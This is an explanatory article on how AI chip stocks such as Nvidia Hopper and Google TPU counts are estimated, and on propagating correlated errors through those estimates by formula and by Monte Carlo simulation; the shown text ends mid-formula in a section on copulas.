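# Correlated uncertainties in AI chip stock estimates

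## How AI chip stocks are estimated and what the error intervals mean

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor specialized for the parallel arithmetic used in training and running AI models. The main families are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. An AI chip stock is the number of these chips that companies have sold or delivered by a certain date, worldwide or to one owner or country. Some estimates subtract chips that have gone out of service.

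The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and judging how well the restrictions work requires some idea of how many chips China has. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had supplied China with as much computing power as 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips provide. If the median figure, 660,000, is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of the country's AI computing power. Researchers also count chips to follow AI progress, because computing power is one of its main inputs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the computing power behind the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, mostly through larger clusters of chips. The parties to an international agreement limiting AI computing power would need a count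 too, because they could hardly set or check a limit without knowing how much each of them already has.

AI chip stocks have to be estimated because most chip companies do not publish unit sales. Nvidia reports revenue every quarter but chip numbers only occasionally. AMD does not regularly report its AI chips separately from its server processors, and Google does not disclose TPU volumes. Amazon was unusually specific in February 2026, when it said that more than 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed".

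### Epoch AI's chip datasets

The most detailed public estimates are in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that went online on January 8, 2026, as The Decoder reported in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). It covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon. Epoch leaves out chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Intel and some startups, which it thinks make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It tries to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, whether or not a data center has switched them on. It does not subtract retired chips because it reasons that sales have grown so fast that old chips hardly affect the total.

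Other Epoch datasets divide the stock by owner, by user and by country. The country figures come from customs records and data on domestic production. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Estimates for single users can be much less precise. Epoch AI puts Google DeepMind's computing power in late 2025 at between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other AI products.

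An H100-equivalent, or H100e, is a unit for adding up chips of different computing power. Epoch divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of the H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, counts as 0.15 H100e. The ratios are based on chip specifications, and performance in real use can differ.

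### The revenue model

For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch starts from money and works back to chips:

*number of chips of one type = compute revenue × hardware share × share of that chip type ÷ average selling price*

The average selling price (ASP) is the company's revenue per chip. The example below calculates it for Nvidia's fiscal year 2025, which ran from February 2024 to January 2025. The figures come from the methodology that Epoch AI publishes with its data. Epoch calculates by quarter, but the example is simplified to a single year.

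Nvidia's data center division earned $115.3 billion in revenue that year. Of this, $102.3 billion was "compute" and the rest was networking equipment, which the model excludes. The compute line contains some software and cloud rental, about $2 billion in 2024, so Epoch assumes 95% to 99% of compute revenue is hardware. The midpoint, 97%, gives $99.2 billion in hardware revenue.

Epoch then divides this sum among chip types. Nvidia does not consistently report sales by chip, but it discloses a fair amount in comments to investors. China accounted for about 13% of revenue in 2024, and Epoch assigns that share, $12.9 billion, to the H20. The first Blackwell chips brought in $11 billion in the last quarter of the fiscal year. Epoch counts the H100 and the H200, its successor with more memory, together and assigns them the remaining $75.3 billion.

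Prices are the hardest input to estimate. For the H100, press reports from 2024 range from $20,000–23,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in the *Financial Times*) to $25,000–40,000 (analysts quoted by CNBC). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later spoke of 4 million Hopper chips sold for $100 billion, or $25,000 each, though both numbers look rounded. Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, which raises its revenue per chip. Epoch used a range of $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024, with a central value of about $28,200. Dividing $75.3 billion by this central value gives 2.67 million chips.

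| Chip | Revenue | Price per chip | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3 billion | $28,200 | 2.67 million | 1 | 2.67 million |
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $12,200 | 1.06 million | 0.15 | 0.16 million |
| B200 (Blackwell) | $11.0 billion | $37,200 | 0.30 million | 2.53 | 0.75 million |
| Total | $99.2 billion | | 4.02 million | | 3.58 million |

In the quarterly table that Epoch AI generated in January 2026, the entries for calendar year 2024 add up to 2.67 million H100s and H200s, 0.96 million H20s and 0.20 million B200s. The H20 and B200 figures are lower than those for the fiscal year mostly because the fiscal year includes January 2025, when Nvidia was selling far more of both than it had a year earlier.

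The estimated number of H100s and H200s depends much more on their price than on the hardware share of revenue. Varying the hardware share between 95% and 99% changes the count by about 2% in either direction, while raising the price from the bottom of its range to the top lowers the count from 3.01 million to 2.35 million. The split between chip types also matters, because a dollar buys more computing power in some chips than in others. A billion dollars of revenue corresponds to about 35,000 H100e if it came from H100s, 68,000 if it came from B200s and 12,000 if it came from H20s. If Epoch attributed too much of Nvidia's revenue to the older generation, it would underestimate total computing power even if the revenue and every price were correct.

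The inputs for other designers are less direct. Google buys its TPUs from the chip company Broadcom, which had $12.2 billion of AI semiconductor revenue in fiscal 2024 and has said that custom accelerators make up 65% to 70% of such revenue. Epoch subtracts roughly $1 billion that Meta spent with Broadcom and arrives at $7–7.5 billion for Google. Epoch has no reliable list of TPU prices, so it adds up the cost of each chip's parts and applies an estimate of Broadcom's profit margin. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch has no revenue model for Huawei and instead combines outside analysts' unit estimates.

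### Packaging and memory as other routes

A second method estimates the number of chips from manufacturing capacity. Nearly all advanced AI chips are made with the help of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which uses a process called CoWoS to join logic dies (the parts that compute) and memory stacks into one accelerator. The industry measures CoWoS capacity in wafers per month. To estimate one customer's chips, an analyst multiplies the monthly wafers by the number of months, the share of capacity the customer has booked and the number of working packages per wafer. Larger packages take up more of the wafer, so the analyst also needs to know which chips TSMC was making. In February 2025, the bank Morgan Stanley used CoWoS allocations to forecast production of 1.1 million Trainium2 and about 180,000 Trainium3 chips for that year. Chips are packaged before they are delivered, so these counts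 run ahead of sales.

The third route uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that sits beside the logic die. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of it. An analyst estimates how many gigabytes they supplied for AI chips and divides by the gigabytes in each chip. The memory per chip is public, but the result again depends on the mix of products. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and an H200 has 141, so the same amount of memory is enough for 76% more H100s than H200s. Packaging and memory are useful to count because they can limit output. A March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies these two, rather than logic dies, as the bottlenecks of AI chip production in 2025. The three routes share some inputs, so they are not fully independent checks on one another.

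### Standard deviation, intervals and correlation

The error of an estimate is the difference between the estimate and the true value. The standard deviation measures the typical size of that error. If the errors average out to zero, it is the square root of the average squared error. The variance is the square of the standard deviation. A 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the estimate's probability distribution, so under that distribution the true value has a 5% chance of lying below the interval and a 5% chance of lying above it. For a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side of the center. This distance is called the half-width and is often given as a percentage of the central value.

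Two further quantities describe how errors move together. The covariance of two errors is the average of their product, again for errors that average zero. It is positive if the two estimates tend to be too high at the same time and too low at the same time. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, a number between -1 and 1:

*correlation = covariance ÷ (standard deviation of first error × standard deviation of second error)*

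Suppose ten people measure a 5-meter room with the same tape. The tape has stretched by 1%, so its marks are too far apart and everyone reads about 4.95 meters. Each person also holds and reads the tape a little differently, which adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 centimeters. These errors are independent from person to person, so averaging the ten readings reduces the standard deviation to about 0.6 centimeters. The 5-centimeter error from the stretched tape is shared by all ten readings, so averaging doesn't remove it. The readings will also agree closely, which can easily be mistaken for accuracy.

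Suppose we don't know what has happened to this tape, only that tapes of its kind are typically off by 1%, or 5 centimeters over the length of the room. The covariance between any two people's errors is then 5² = 25 square centimeters. Each person's error has a variance of 5² + 2² = 29 square centimeters, so the correlation is 25/29, or 0.86. The average of all ten readings has a standard deviation of √(25 + 4/10) = 5.0 centimeters, only slightly less than the 5.4 centimeters for a single reading. Someone who assumed the ten errors were independent would calculate √(29/10) = 1.7 centimeters instead and report an interval a third as wide as it should be.

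In a chip model, the price can be a shared source of error. If the assumed price of an H100 is 10% too high, every count that uses it comes out about 9% too low.

### How the intervals are set

Modelers usually give chip prices a log-normal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the price follows a bell curve. This distribution rules out negative prices, and it suits uncertainty about prices, which tends to be a factor, such as 1.2 either way, rather than a fixed number of dollars. The median of a log-normal distribution is the geometric mean of the two ends of its interval. For the H100's range of $25,000 to $32,000, that is about $28,300, slightly below the midpoint. If that range is a 90% interval, the standard deviation is about 7.5%. The asymmetry is easier to see in wide ranges. The upper end of Epoch's smuggling estimate is 940,000 H100e above the median and the lower end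 only 370,000 below it, but as ratios the distances are almost equal, at 2.4 and 2.3.

Log-normal distributions are also mathematically convenient. The revenue model multiplies and divides its inputs, and taking logarithms turns these operations into addition and subtraction. If the inputs are independent and log-normal, the resulting number of chips is therefore log-normal too. For AMD's chips, however, Epoch treats every price within the reported range as equally likely.

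The ranges are largely judgment. For Nvidia's GB200 systems, the evidence suggested prices of $35,000–40,000 per chip, and Epoch widened this to $33,000–42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled". It describes its unit ranges for Huawei in nearly the same words. Most of its intervals extend from the median by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, but they vary a good deal with the evidence. For the third quarter of 2024, the January table lists 791,000 H100s and H200s, with an interval of 676,000 to 930,000, and 40,000 of Google's TPU v6e, then just entering production, with an interval of 16,000 to 72,000. An interval also covers only the uncertainties included in the model. Epoch sets sales of the L40, a lesser Nvidia data center chip, to zero, and the interval does not allow for that being wrong.

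### Size and growth of the world stock

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which announced the database, put the world stock at more than 15 million H100e. Epoch's methodology now gives about 20 million through 2025, over half of it sold in that year. The number of physical chips by late 2025 also happened to be roughly 20 million, because the many chips weaker than an H100 roughly offset the fewer stronger ones. Single entries are typically uncertain by a factor of 1.5, and applying that factor to the whole 20 million would give a range of 13 to 30 million. The right interval for the total may be much narrower, depending on how independent the entries' errors are.

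Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, cites Epoch data in which more than 60 large data centers, finished or under construction, total about 12 million H100e, or some 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power. This implies a world total of about 44 million in mid-2026, but only roughly, because the 12 million may include unfinished sites. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the growth of 8-bit computing capacity at 2.6 times a year. At that rate, 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 would have grown to only 32 million by mid-2026. These figures probably can't narrow the mid-2026 stock beyond a range of 30 to 45 million H100e.

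In January 2026 Epoch estimated that the computing power sold per quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the quarterly figures and calculated the interval from the scatter of the points around the line. The interval doesn't include errors in the quarterly figures, such as a wrong price for a whole generation of chips, unless they add to the scatter.

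Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found a lower rate, with quarterly additions growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The difference probably arises mostly because the earlier fit included 2023, when additions grew roughly sixfold as Nvidia brought out the H100. There are signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant and notes that they may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its next chip, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Google's supply has sped up in the meantime. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, providing 2 million H100e of computing power, twice as much as in the quarter before.

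## Propagating errors by formula

Epoch's January 2026 table gives a median and a 90% interval for Nvidia's H100 and H200 sales in each quarter of 2024, but no total for the year. Adding the four medians gives 2.67 million chips, but the interval for that total depends on how the four errors are correlated. Error propagation means calculating the uncertainty of a model's result from the uncertainties of its inputs. The simplest method is a formula that uses the standard deviation of each input, the correlations between the inputs, and how strongly the result responds to each input.

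### The law of propagation

Laboratories around the world take this formula from the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM). The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a group of international standards and scientific organizations, maintains the guide. The official text of its core part is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a lightly corrected version of a 1995 guide.

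Suppose an analyst calculates a result *y* from two inputs. If the first input is off by a small amount *e₁* and the second by *e₂*, the result is off by about *c₁e₁ + c₂e₂*. The factors *c₁* and *c₂* are the sensitivity coefficients, that is, the change in the result per unit change in each input (in calculus, the partial derivatives). Squaring the sum and averaging over all possible errors gives what JCGM (2008) calls the law of propagation of uncertainty:

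*s(y)² = c₁²s₁² + c₂²s₂² + 2c₁c₂r s₁s₂*

Here *s₁* and *s₂* are the standard deviations of the two inputs, and *r* is the correlation between their errors. With more inputs, the formula has one squared term for each input and one covariance term for each pair. The formula is first-order because it treats the model as a straight line over the range of the errors. An analyst who has the model only as computer code can find *c × s* for an input without calculus by running the model with that input one standard deviation above its central estimate, running it again with the input one standard deviation below, and taking half of the first result minus the second.

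Published ranges first have to be converted to standard deviations. If a range is the 90% interval of a normal distribution, the standard deviation is the half-width divided by 1.645. If every value in the range is equally likely and no value outside it is possible, the divisor is √3, or about 1.73. The 2024 price range of an H100, $25,000 to $32,000, has a half-width of $3,500, so the standard deviation is $2,130 under the first assumption and $2,020 under the second. The choice of distribution makes little difference here. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, its medians and intervals also hardly changed when it replaced the uniform distribution it once used for AMD's prices with a log-normal one.

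The correlation can matter much more. If *r* is zero, the covariance term vanishes and the squared terms add up, so errors of 3 and 4 units combine to 5. If *r* is 1 and both coefficients are positive, the errors add up to 7. JCGM illustrates this with ten 1,000-ohm resistors that a laboratory has calibrated against the same standard resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm. Connected in series, they have a resistance of 10,000 ohms with a standard deviation of 1 ohm. Treating the ten errors as independent would give a standard deviation of 0.32 ohms.

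### Sums, products and ratios

Chip models mostly add, multiply and divide. For a sum, both sensitivity coefficients are 1:

*s(x₁ + x₂)² = s₁² + s₂² + 2r s₁s₂*

For a difference, the second coefficient is -1, so the last term is subtracted instead. Products and ratios become sums and differences in logarithms, and a small error in a logarithm is almost the same as a relative error. An error of 0.05 in the logarithm of a price, for example, means a price about 5% too high. Writing *u₁* and *u₂* for the relative standard deviations of the inputs,

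*u(x₁ × x₂)² = u₁² + u₂² + 2r u₁u₂*

*u(x₁ ÷ x₂)² = u₁² + u₂² − 2r u₁u₂*

Correlation increases the uncertainty of the result if the covariance term is positive and reduces it if the term is negative. The term's sign depends on the two coefficients as well as on *r*. Positively correlated errors reinforce each other in a sum or a product, but partly cancel in a difference or a ratio. Negatively correlated errors do the opposite. The table shows the relative standard deviation of the result when each input has a relative standard deviation of 10%.

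| Correlation | Sum of two equal quantities | Product | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 17.3% |
| 0 | 7.1% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| 0.5 | 8.7% | 17.3% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 20.0% | 0% |

Negative correlations arise in chip models when an analyst divides a known revenue among several products. If Epoch assigns $1 billion too much to the H100 and $1 billion too little to the B200, it counts about 35,000 H100s too many and 27,000 B200s too few. The total number of chips is too high by fewer than 9,000. The errors cancel less well in computing power, because the missing B200s equal about 68,000 H100e, compared with about 35,000 for the extra H100s.

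Epoch's price estimate for the GB300, a later Blackwell system, is a product of two uncertain quantities. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from $33,000–42,000 per chip for the GB200 and adds a premium of 10% to 20%, assuming the premium is uncorrelated with the GB200 price. If both ranges are log-normal 90% intervals, the relative standard deviation is 7.3% for the GB200 price and 2.6% for the premium factor (1.1 to 1.2). The formula gives √(7.3² + 2.6²) = 7.8% for the product, or an interval of about $37,600 to $48,600. Epoch's published range is $38,000 to $49,000. A correlation of 1 would give $36,300 to $50,400, the same range as multiplying the two low ends together and the two high ends together.

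The revenue model contains products and a ratio. For the H100s and H200s of the third quarter of 2024, the interval in the January table implies a relative standard deviation of 9.7%. The price range contributes 7.5% and the hardware share a little over 1%. If all these errors are independent, their squares add, which leaves about 6% for everything else, probably mostly the split of revenue between chip types.

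### The 2024 Hopper total

The January table from Epoch AI has the following figures for the H100 and H200, in thousands of chips:

| Quarter of 2024 | Median | 90% interval | Half-width | Half-width as % of median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 550.5 | 466.8–647.1 | 90.2 | 16.4% |
| Second | 648.8 | 552.1–761.6 | 104.8 | 16.1% |
| Third | 791.3 | 675.9–930.0 | 127.1 | 16.1% |
| Fourth | 681.3 | 580.3–797.0 | 108.3 | 15.9% |
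| Total | 2,671.9 | | | |

The propagation law works for half-widths as well as for standard deviations if the errors are roughly normal, because each half-width is then the same multiple of a standard deviation. If the four errors are independent, their squares add up:

*√(90.2² + 104.8² + 127.1² + 108.3²) = 217*

This is 8.1% of the total, so the annual interval would run from 2.46 to 2.89 million chips. If the errors are fully correlated, the half-widths add up to 430,000, or 16.1%, and the interval runs from 2.24 to 3.10 million. The second interval is about twice as wide as the first, although both use the same quarterly estimates. With four equal errors, the ratio would be exactly √4, or 2.

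Most readers who combine published intervals will probably add the squared uncertainties without thinking about correlation. JCGM allows an analyst to treat a covariance as zero when there is too little information to evaluate it. Cox and van der Veen are stricter in *Examples of evaluating measurement uncertainty*, where they point out that leaving out a covariance amounts to setting it to zero, which needs a justification. A newer introduction to the GUM, JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), also warns against neglecting dependencies between inputs without good reason. The stricter advice suits chip estimates better, because an analyst can often tell from the inputs where a correlation comes from and roughly how large it is.

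### Deriving the correlation from a shared price

Epoch uses a single price range for all of 2024. If the true average price was above the middle of that range, Epoch probably counted too many chips in every quarter. Each quarter's relative error therefore has a part that comes from the price and is the same in all four quarters, and a part that comes from everything else:

*error in quarter 1 = shared part + own part 1*

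*error in quarter 2 = shared part + own part 2*

If the own parts are independent of each other and of the shared part, the covariance of the two errors is simply the variance of the shared part, as with the stretched tape. If both quarters have the same standard deviation, it follows that

*correlation = variance of the shared part ÷ total variance*

The correlation between two estimates is thus the fraction of their variance that comes from a shared input. If the fractions differ, the correlation is their geometric mean. For instance, all of the GB200 price error also enters the GB300 price, where it makes up about 89% of the variance. The correlation between the two prices is then √(1 × 0.89) = 0.94, so if one price is wrong, the other nearly always is too.

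JCGM derives the same rule for its resistors. If comparing a resistor with the standard adds as much uncertainty as the standard has, half of the variance is shared and the correlation between two resistors is 0.5. If the comparison is ten times more precise than the standard, the correlation is 0.99. In *Examples of evaluating measurement uncertainty*, two thermometers depend on the same reference thermometer and water bath, and their stated uncertainties imply a correlation of about 0.7. Including this correlation makes the standard deviation of their average 30% larger.

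For the Hopper chips, the calculation has three steps.

1. The price range of $25,000 to $32,000 has a width of ln(32/25) = 0.247 in logarithms. A 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation is 0.247/3.29 = 0.075 and the variance is 0.0056.
2. The interval for the third quarter has a width of ln(930.0/675.9) = 0.319, which gives a standard deviation of 0.097 and a variance of 0.0094. The price therefore explains 0.0056/0.0094 = 60% of the variance. For the other quarters, in order, the figures are 57%, 59% and 61%. The average is 59%, so the correlation between any two quarters is about 0.59.
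3. If all pairs have the same correlation *r*, the propagation law for a sum becomes

*(half-width of total)² = (1 − r) × (sum of squared half-widths) + r × (sum of half-widths)²*

The sum of squared half-widths is about 47,000 and the square of their sum is about 185,200. With *r* = 0.59, the right-hand side is 128,500. Its square root is 359, or 13.4% of the total, so the annual interval runs from 2.31 to 3.03 million chips.

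The analyst can get the same result without using correlations by rewriting the model so that the price appears only once. The analyst adds the four quarters' revenues and divides the sum by the price, rather than dividing each quarter separately. The price contributes ±12.3% to the total. The other errors, about ±10.3% in each quarter, shrink to ±5.2% when added over the year. Combining the two gives √(12.3² + 5.2²) ≈ 13.4%, as before. JCGM recommends this approach where it is practical, and simulations can do the same by using one random price for all quarters.

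The 13.4% figure assumes, among other things, that the January table used a price range of $25,000–32,000. Epoch AI has reported fixing a bug that made its code use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, and later raising its price assumptions, so the table may have used a somewhat different range. With the 2023 range of $27,000–35,000, the correlation would be 0.65 and the annual half-width 13.8%.

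Errors in different quarters may also be correlated for reasons other than the shared price. Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about a month after calendar quarters do, and Epoch interpolates between them to estimate calendar-quarter figures. Sales from February to April 2024, for example, contribute to both the first and the second calendar quarter. If each calendar quarter takes a third of its chips from one fiscal quarter and two thirds from the next, the remaining errors of neighboring quarters have a correlation of roughly 0.4, and the annual half-width rises to 14.0%. But SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had cut H100 prices by September 2024, so the price error may not have been the same all year. If the price errors of different quarters had a correlation of only 0.8, the half-width would be 12.5%. None of these changes brings the half-width close to the 8.1% for independent quarters.

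### Shared errors in a growing total

The example follows a general rule. For *n* equal estimates with the same half-width *h* (as a percentage) and the same correlation *r* between each pair, the half-width of the total is

*h × √(r + (1 − r)/n)*

The second term under the root shrinks as more estimates are added, while the first stays the same. With a half-width of 16.1% per quarter and a correlation of 0.59, the total's half-width is 13.4% over four quarters and 12.7% over twelve, and it cannot fall below 12.4% however many quarters are added. If the errors were independent, it would be 4.6% over twelve quarters. Measured in chips, independent errors grow with the square root of *n*, while the shared error grows in proportion to the total.

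Assuming independence can make the uncertainty in the annual total depend on how finely the data are divided. Suppose Epoch had published monthly figures for 2024, using the same price range and giving every month an interval of ±16%. A reader who assumed independence would calculate an annual interval of ±4.6% instead of ±8.1%, without any new information about Nvidia's sales.

Whether an error is shared depends on the total being estimated. Similarly, JCGM declines to classify errors permanently as "random" or "systematic", because the same error can be either, depending on how an analyst uses the quantity. The 2024 price error affects all sales of that year. It is also correlated with the price errors of other years, but more weakly, because Epoch AI sets a new range for each year. Epoch AI raised both the 2024 and the 2025 range partly because of Jensen Huang's statement about 4 million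 Hopper chips, so if that statement is misleading, both ranges are probably off in the same direction.

### Where the formula fails

The first-order formula works well for small errors. For the Hopper total, it gives an interval of 2.31 to 3.03 million chips, while working with logarithms gives 2.34 to 3.05 million. The endpoints differ by about 1%, which is negligible compared with the width of the interval.

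Calculating errors on a linear scale distorts wide intervals. With Epoch's typical factor of 1.5, an estimate of 100,000 chips has an interval of 67,000 to 150,000. If the estimate is log-normal, the standard deviation of its logarithm is 0.25. Treating this as a relative error on a linear scale gives 59,000 to 141,000, which is too low at both ends. When the factor is more than about 2.7, the lower end falls below zero. Using logarithms avoids the problem for products and ratios, but not for sums, because a sum of log-normal quantities is not log-normal.

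Dividing by an uncertain price causes a related problem, because a price 30% below the estimate raises the number of chips by 43%, while a price 30% above it lowers the number by only 23%. JCGM gives additional terms for such cases. If the price is normally distributed with relative standard deviation *u*, they change the relative variance of the result from *u²* to *u² + 8u⁴*. This raises the standard deviation of the result by only 2% when *u* is 7.5%, but by 22% when *u* is 25%. Strictly speaking, the variance of the result is infinite, because a normal distribution allows prices arbitrarily close to zero. This doesn't matter in practice for the H100, whose price would have to be off by 13 standard deviations to reach zero, but it is another reason to prefer log-normal prices.

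The formula can give impossible intervals for shares near 0 or 1, and logarithms only partly fix this. Suppose a new chip makes up 10% of a quarter's revenue, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, and an older chip makes up the rest. The formula gives the new chip a 90% interval from -2% to 22% and the older chip one from 78% to 102%. Using logarithms keeps the new chip's interval above zero, but the older chip's can still exceed 100%.

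Real entries can have similarly awkward distributions. For AMD's MI250X, an older chip whose sales were fading in the second quarter of 2024, Epoch AI gives a median of 6,645 chips and an interval of 1,363 to 12,299. The two ends are almost equally far from the median in number of chips, but the median is 4.9 times the lower end, while the upper end is only 1.9 times the median. A log-normal distribution with the same interval would have a median of about 4,100.

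Intervals can also be wrong even when the standard deviations are correct. JCGM notes that the formula can carry standard deviations through a model whatever the shape of the distributions, but can carry 90% intervals through only if the inputs are normal. In its 2023 introduction, JCGM therefore treats simulation as the standard for checking the formula. If the two agree closely enough for the purpose, JCGM considers the formula acceptable. Otherwise, it advises analysts to consider another method, such as the simulation itself.

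## Propagating errors by simulation

A Monte Carlo simulation finds the uncertainty of a result by calculating it thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs. It needs no sensitivity coefficients, and it works with wide or skewed distributions, for which the first-order formula can fail. The procedure that JCGM describes in Supplement 1 to the GUM (2008) comes down to five steps:

1. Choose a probability distribution for each input, or a joint distribution for inputs whose errors are related.
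2. Draw a random value for every input.
3. Calculate the result from these values and save it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Sort the saved results and read off the percentiles.

With 10,000 results sorted from lowest to highest, the 90% interval runs from about the 500th to the 9,500th. JCGM uses the average of the results as the estimate, while Epoch AI reports the median. The randomness is only a method of calculation. Nvidia's average H100 price in 2024 was a definite number, and the spread of the draws represents outsiders' uncertainty about it.

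### One price or four

The pseudocode below simulates Nvidia's H100 and H200 sales in 2024 in two ways. The revenue figures yield Epoch's quarterly medians at a price of about $28,300. The price range is Epoch's $25,000 to $32,000, and a second random factor of 6.3% covers all other errors.

```
revenue = [15.57, 18.35, 22.38, 19.27]     # $ billion per quarter

# Version with quarterly prices
repeat 10,000 times:
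    total = 0
    for each quarter q:
        price = lognormal(p5 = 25, p95 = 32)          # $ thousand
        rev   = revenue[q] × lognormal(median = 1, log_sd = 0.063)
        total = total + rev ÷ price                    # million chips
    save total
print 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of saved totals

# Version with an annual price
repeat 10,000 times:
    price = lognormal(p5 = 25, p95 = 32)
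    total = 0
    for each quarter q:
        rev   = revenue[q] × lognormal(median = 1, log_sd = 0.063)
        total = total + rev ÷ price
    save total
print 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of saved totals
```

The only difference is the position of the line that draws the price. As the number of draws grows, the results approach these values:

| Version | Median | 90% interval | Half-width | Chance of more than 3 million |
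|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly prices | 2.68 million | 2.47–2.91 million | 8.1% | 1% |
| Annual price | 2.68 million | 2.34–3.06 million | 13.4% | 8% |

The half-widths match those from the formula, both when the quarters are independent and when they share a price. Each quarter's interval is the same in both versions (for example, about 670,000 to 930,000 chips for the third quarter), so a reader can't tell from the quarterly results alone which version produced them.

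A simulation includes only the dependence between inputs that the modeler specifies. A modeler who draws two inputs separately assumes that their errors are independent, even without having considered the question. In JCGM's scheme, the modeler chooses a joint distribution in the first stage, which requires knowledge of the subject. The later stages are pure calculation and can't reveal a missing correlation.

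### How many draws are enough

More draws reduce only the sampling noise. Epoch AI uses 10,000 draws in its chip components dataset, which estimates the quantities of logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM used in AI chips. In the annual-price version above, 10,000 draws would leave each end of the interval uncertain by 4,000 to 5,000 chips, or less than 0.2%. A million draws would cut this to a tenth. But if the annual price is the right assumption, the quarterly version puts the lower end about 130,000 chips too high, and more draws would not correct that error.

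As a rule of thumb, JCGM recommends at least 10,000 ÷ (1 − *p*) draws for an interval with probability *p*, which is 100,000 for a 90% interval. It also describes an adaptive procedure that adds draws until the results are stable. For models that take very long to run, it suggests only 50 or 100 runs and assuming that the result is normally distributed. Epoch's 10,000 draws are fewer than this rule recommends, but the difference hardly matters when the inputs are uncertain by 10% or more.

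### Writing dependence into a simulation

The simplest way to model a dependence is to draw a shared input once and use that value wherever the input appears, as the annual-price version does. Reusing a draw also produces negative correlations where appropriate. Epoch's components dataset assumes that TSMC makes the logic wafers 12 weeks before the chips are sold, and that packaging and memory follow 4 weeks later. If the true lag is longer, some wafers belong in an earlier quarter, so one quarter's estimate is too high and its neighbor's is too low. If a model draws the lag once per run and applies it to every quarter, these errors mostly cancel over the year. Epoch lists the lag as one reason its quarterly estimates are less certain than its annual totals.

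Inputs often share only part of their error. A modeler can then give them a common factor. For the price in quarter *q*, for example,

*error in log price = s × (√r × common + √(1 − r) × own part of quarter q)*

Here *common* and the four own parts are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Each quarter's price error then has standard deviation *s*, and the errors in any two quarters have correlation *r*. With *r* = 0.8, the simulation gives the same annual half-width as the formula, 12.5%. The modeler could link the 2024 and 2025 prices in the same way, because Jensen Huang's statement influenced both ranges.

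If each pair of inputs has its own correlation, JCGM's recipe starts from a table of all the variances and covariances. For two inputs it reduces to

*first error = s₁ × z₁*

*second error = s₂ × (r × z₁ + √(1 − r²) × z₂)*

where *z₁* and *z₂* are again independent normal draws. With log-normal inputs, the modeler applies this to the logarithms. The correlations have to be compatible with one another. If the H100 price has a correlation of 0.9 with the B200 price, and the B200 price has a correlation of 0.9 with the H20 price, then the H100 and H20 prices cannot be uncorrelated. Models built from common factors avoid such contradictions automatically.

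JCGM's recipe covers only normal distributions. In 1982 the statisticians Ronald Iman and W. J. Conover published a method that works with any mixture of distributions. It controls the rank correlation, the correlation between the positions that the draws take when sorted by size. The modeler draws each input separately and puts the draws in a table with one column per input, then fills a second table of the same size with correlated normal numbers. The modeler then reorders each column of draws so that its ranks match those in the same column of the second table. If the second table's price column has its largest number in row 17, the highest price drawn goes into row 17.

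Reordering draws changes only which values are paired, so each input keeps its own distribution. This makes the method useful for draws that already exist, such as the saved results of two separate models. But the modeler has to specify the correlation, whereas reusing a draw lets the correlation follow from the model's structure.

### Copulas and extreme values

A copula is a function that combines separate distributions into a joint distribution. It specifies how the inputs' percentiles are related, regardless of each input's own distribution. To simulate two prices, the modeler draws a pair of percentiles from the copula, say the 12th and the 20th, and looks up the value at each percentile in that price's distribution. With a Gaussian copula, the modeler gets the percentiles by drawing correlated normal numbers and converting each one to its percentile. The Iman-Conover method approximates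 this copula.

Two copulas with the same correlation can differ greatly in how often both inputs take extreme values together. One member of the Clayton family of copulas has the formula

*C(u, v) = 1 ÷ √(1/u² + 1/v² − 1)*

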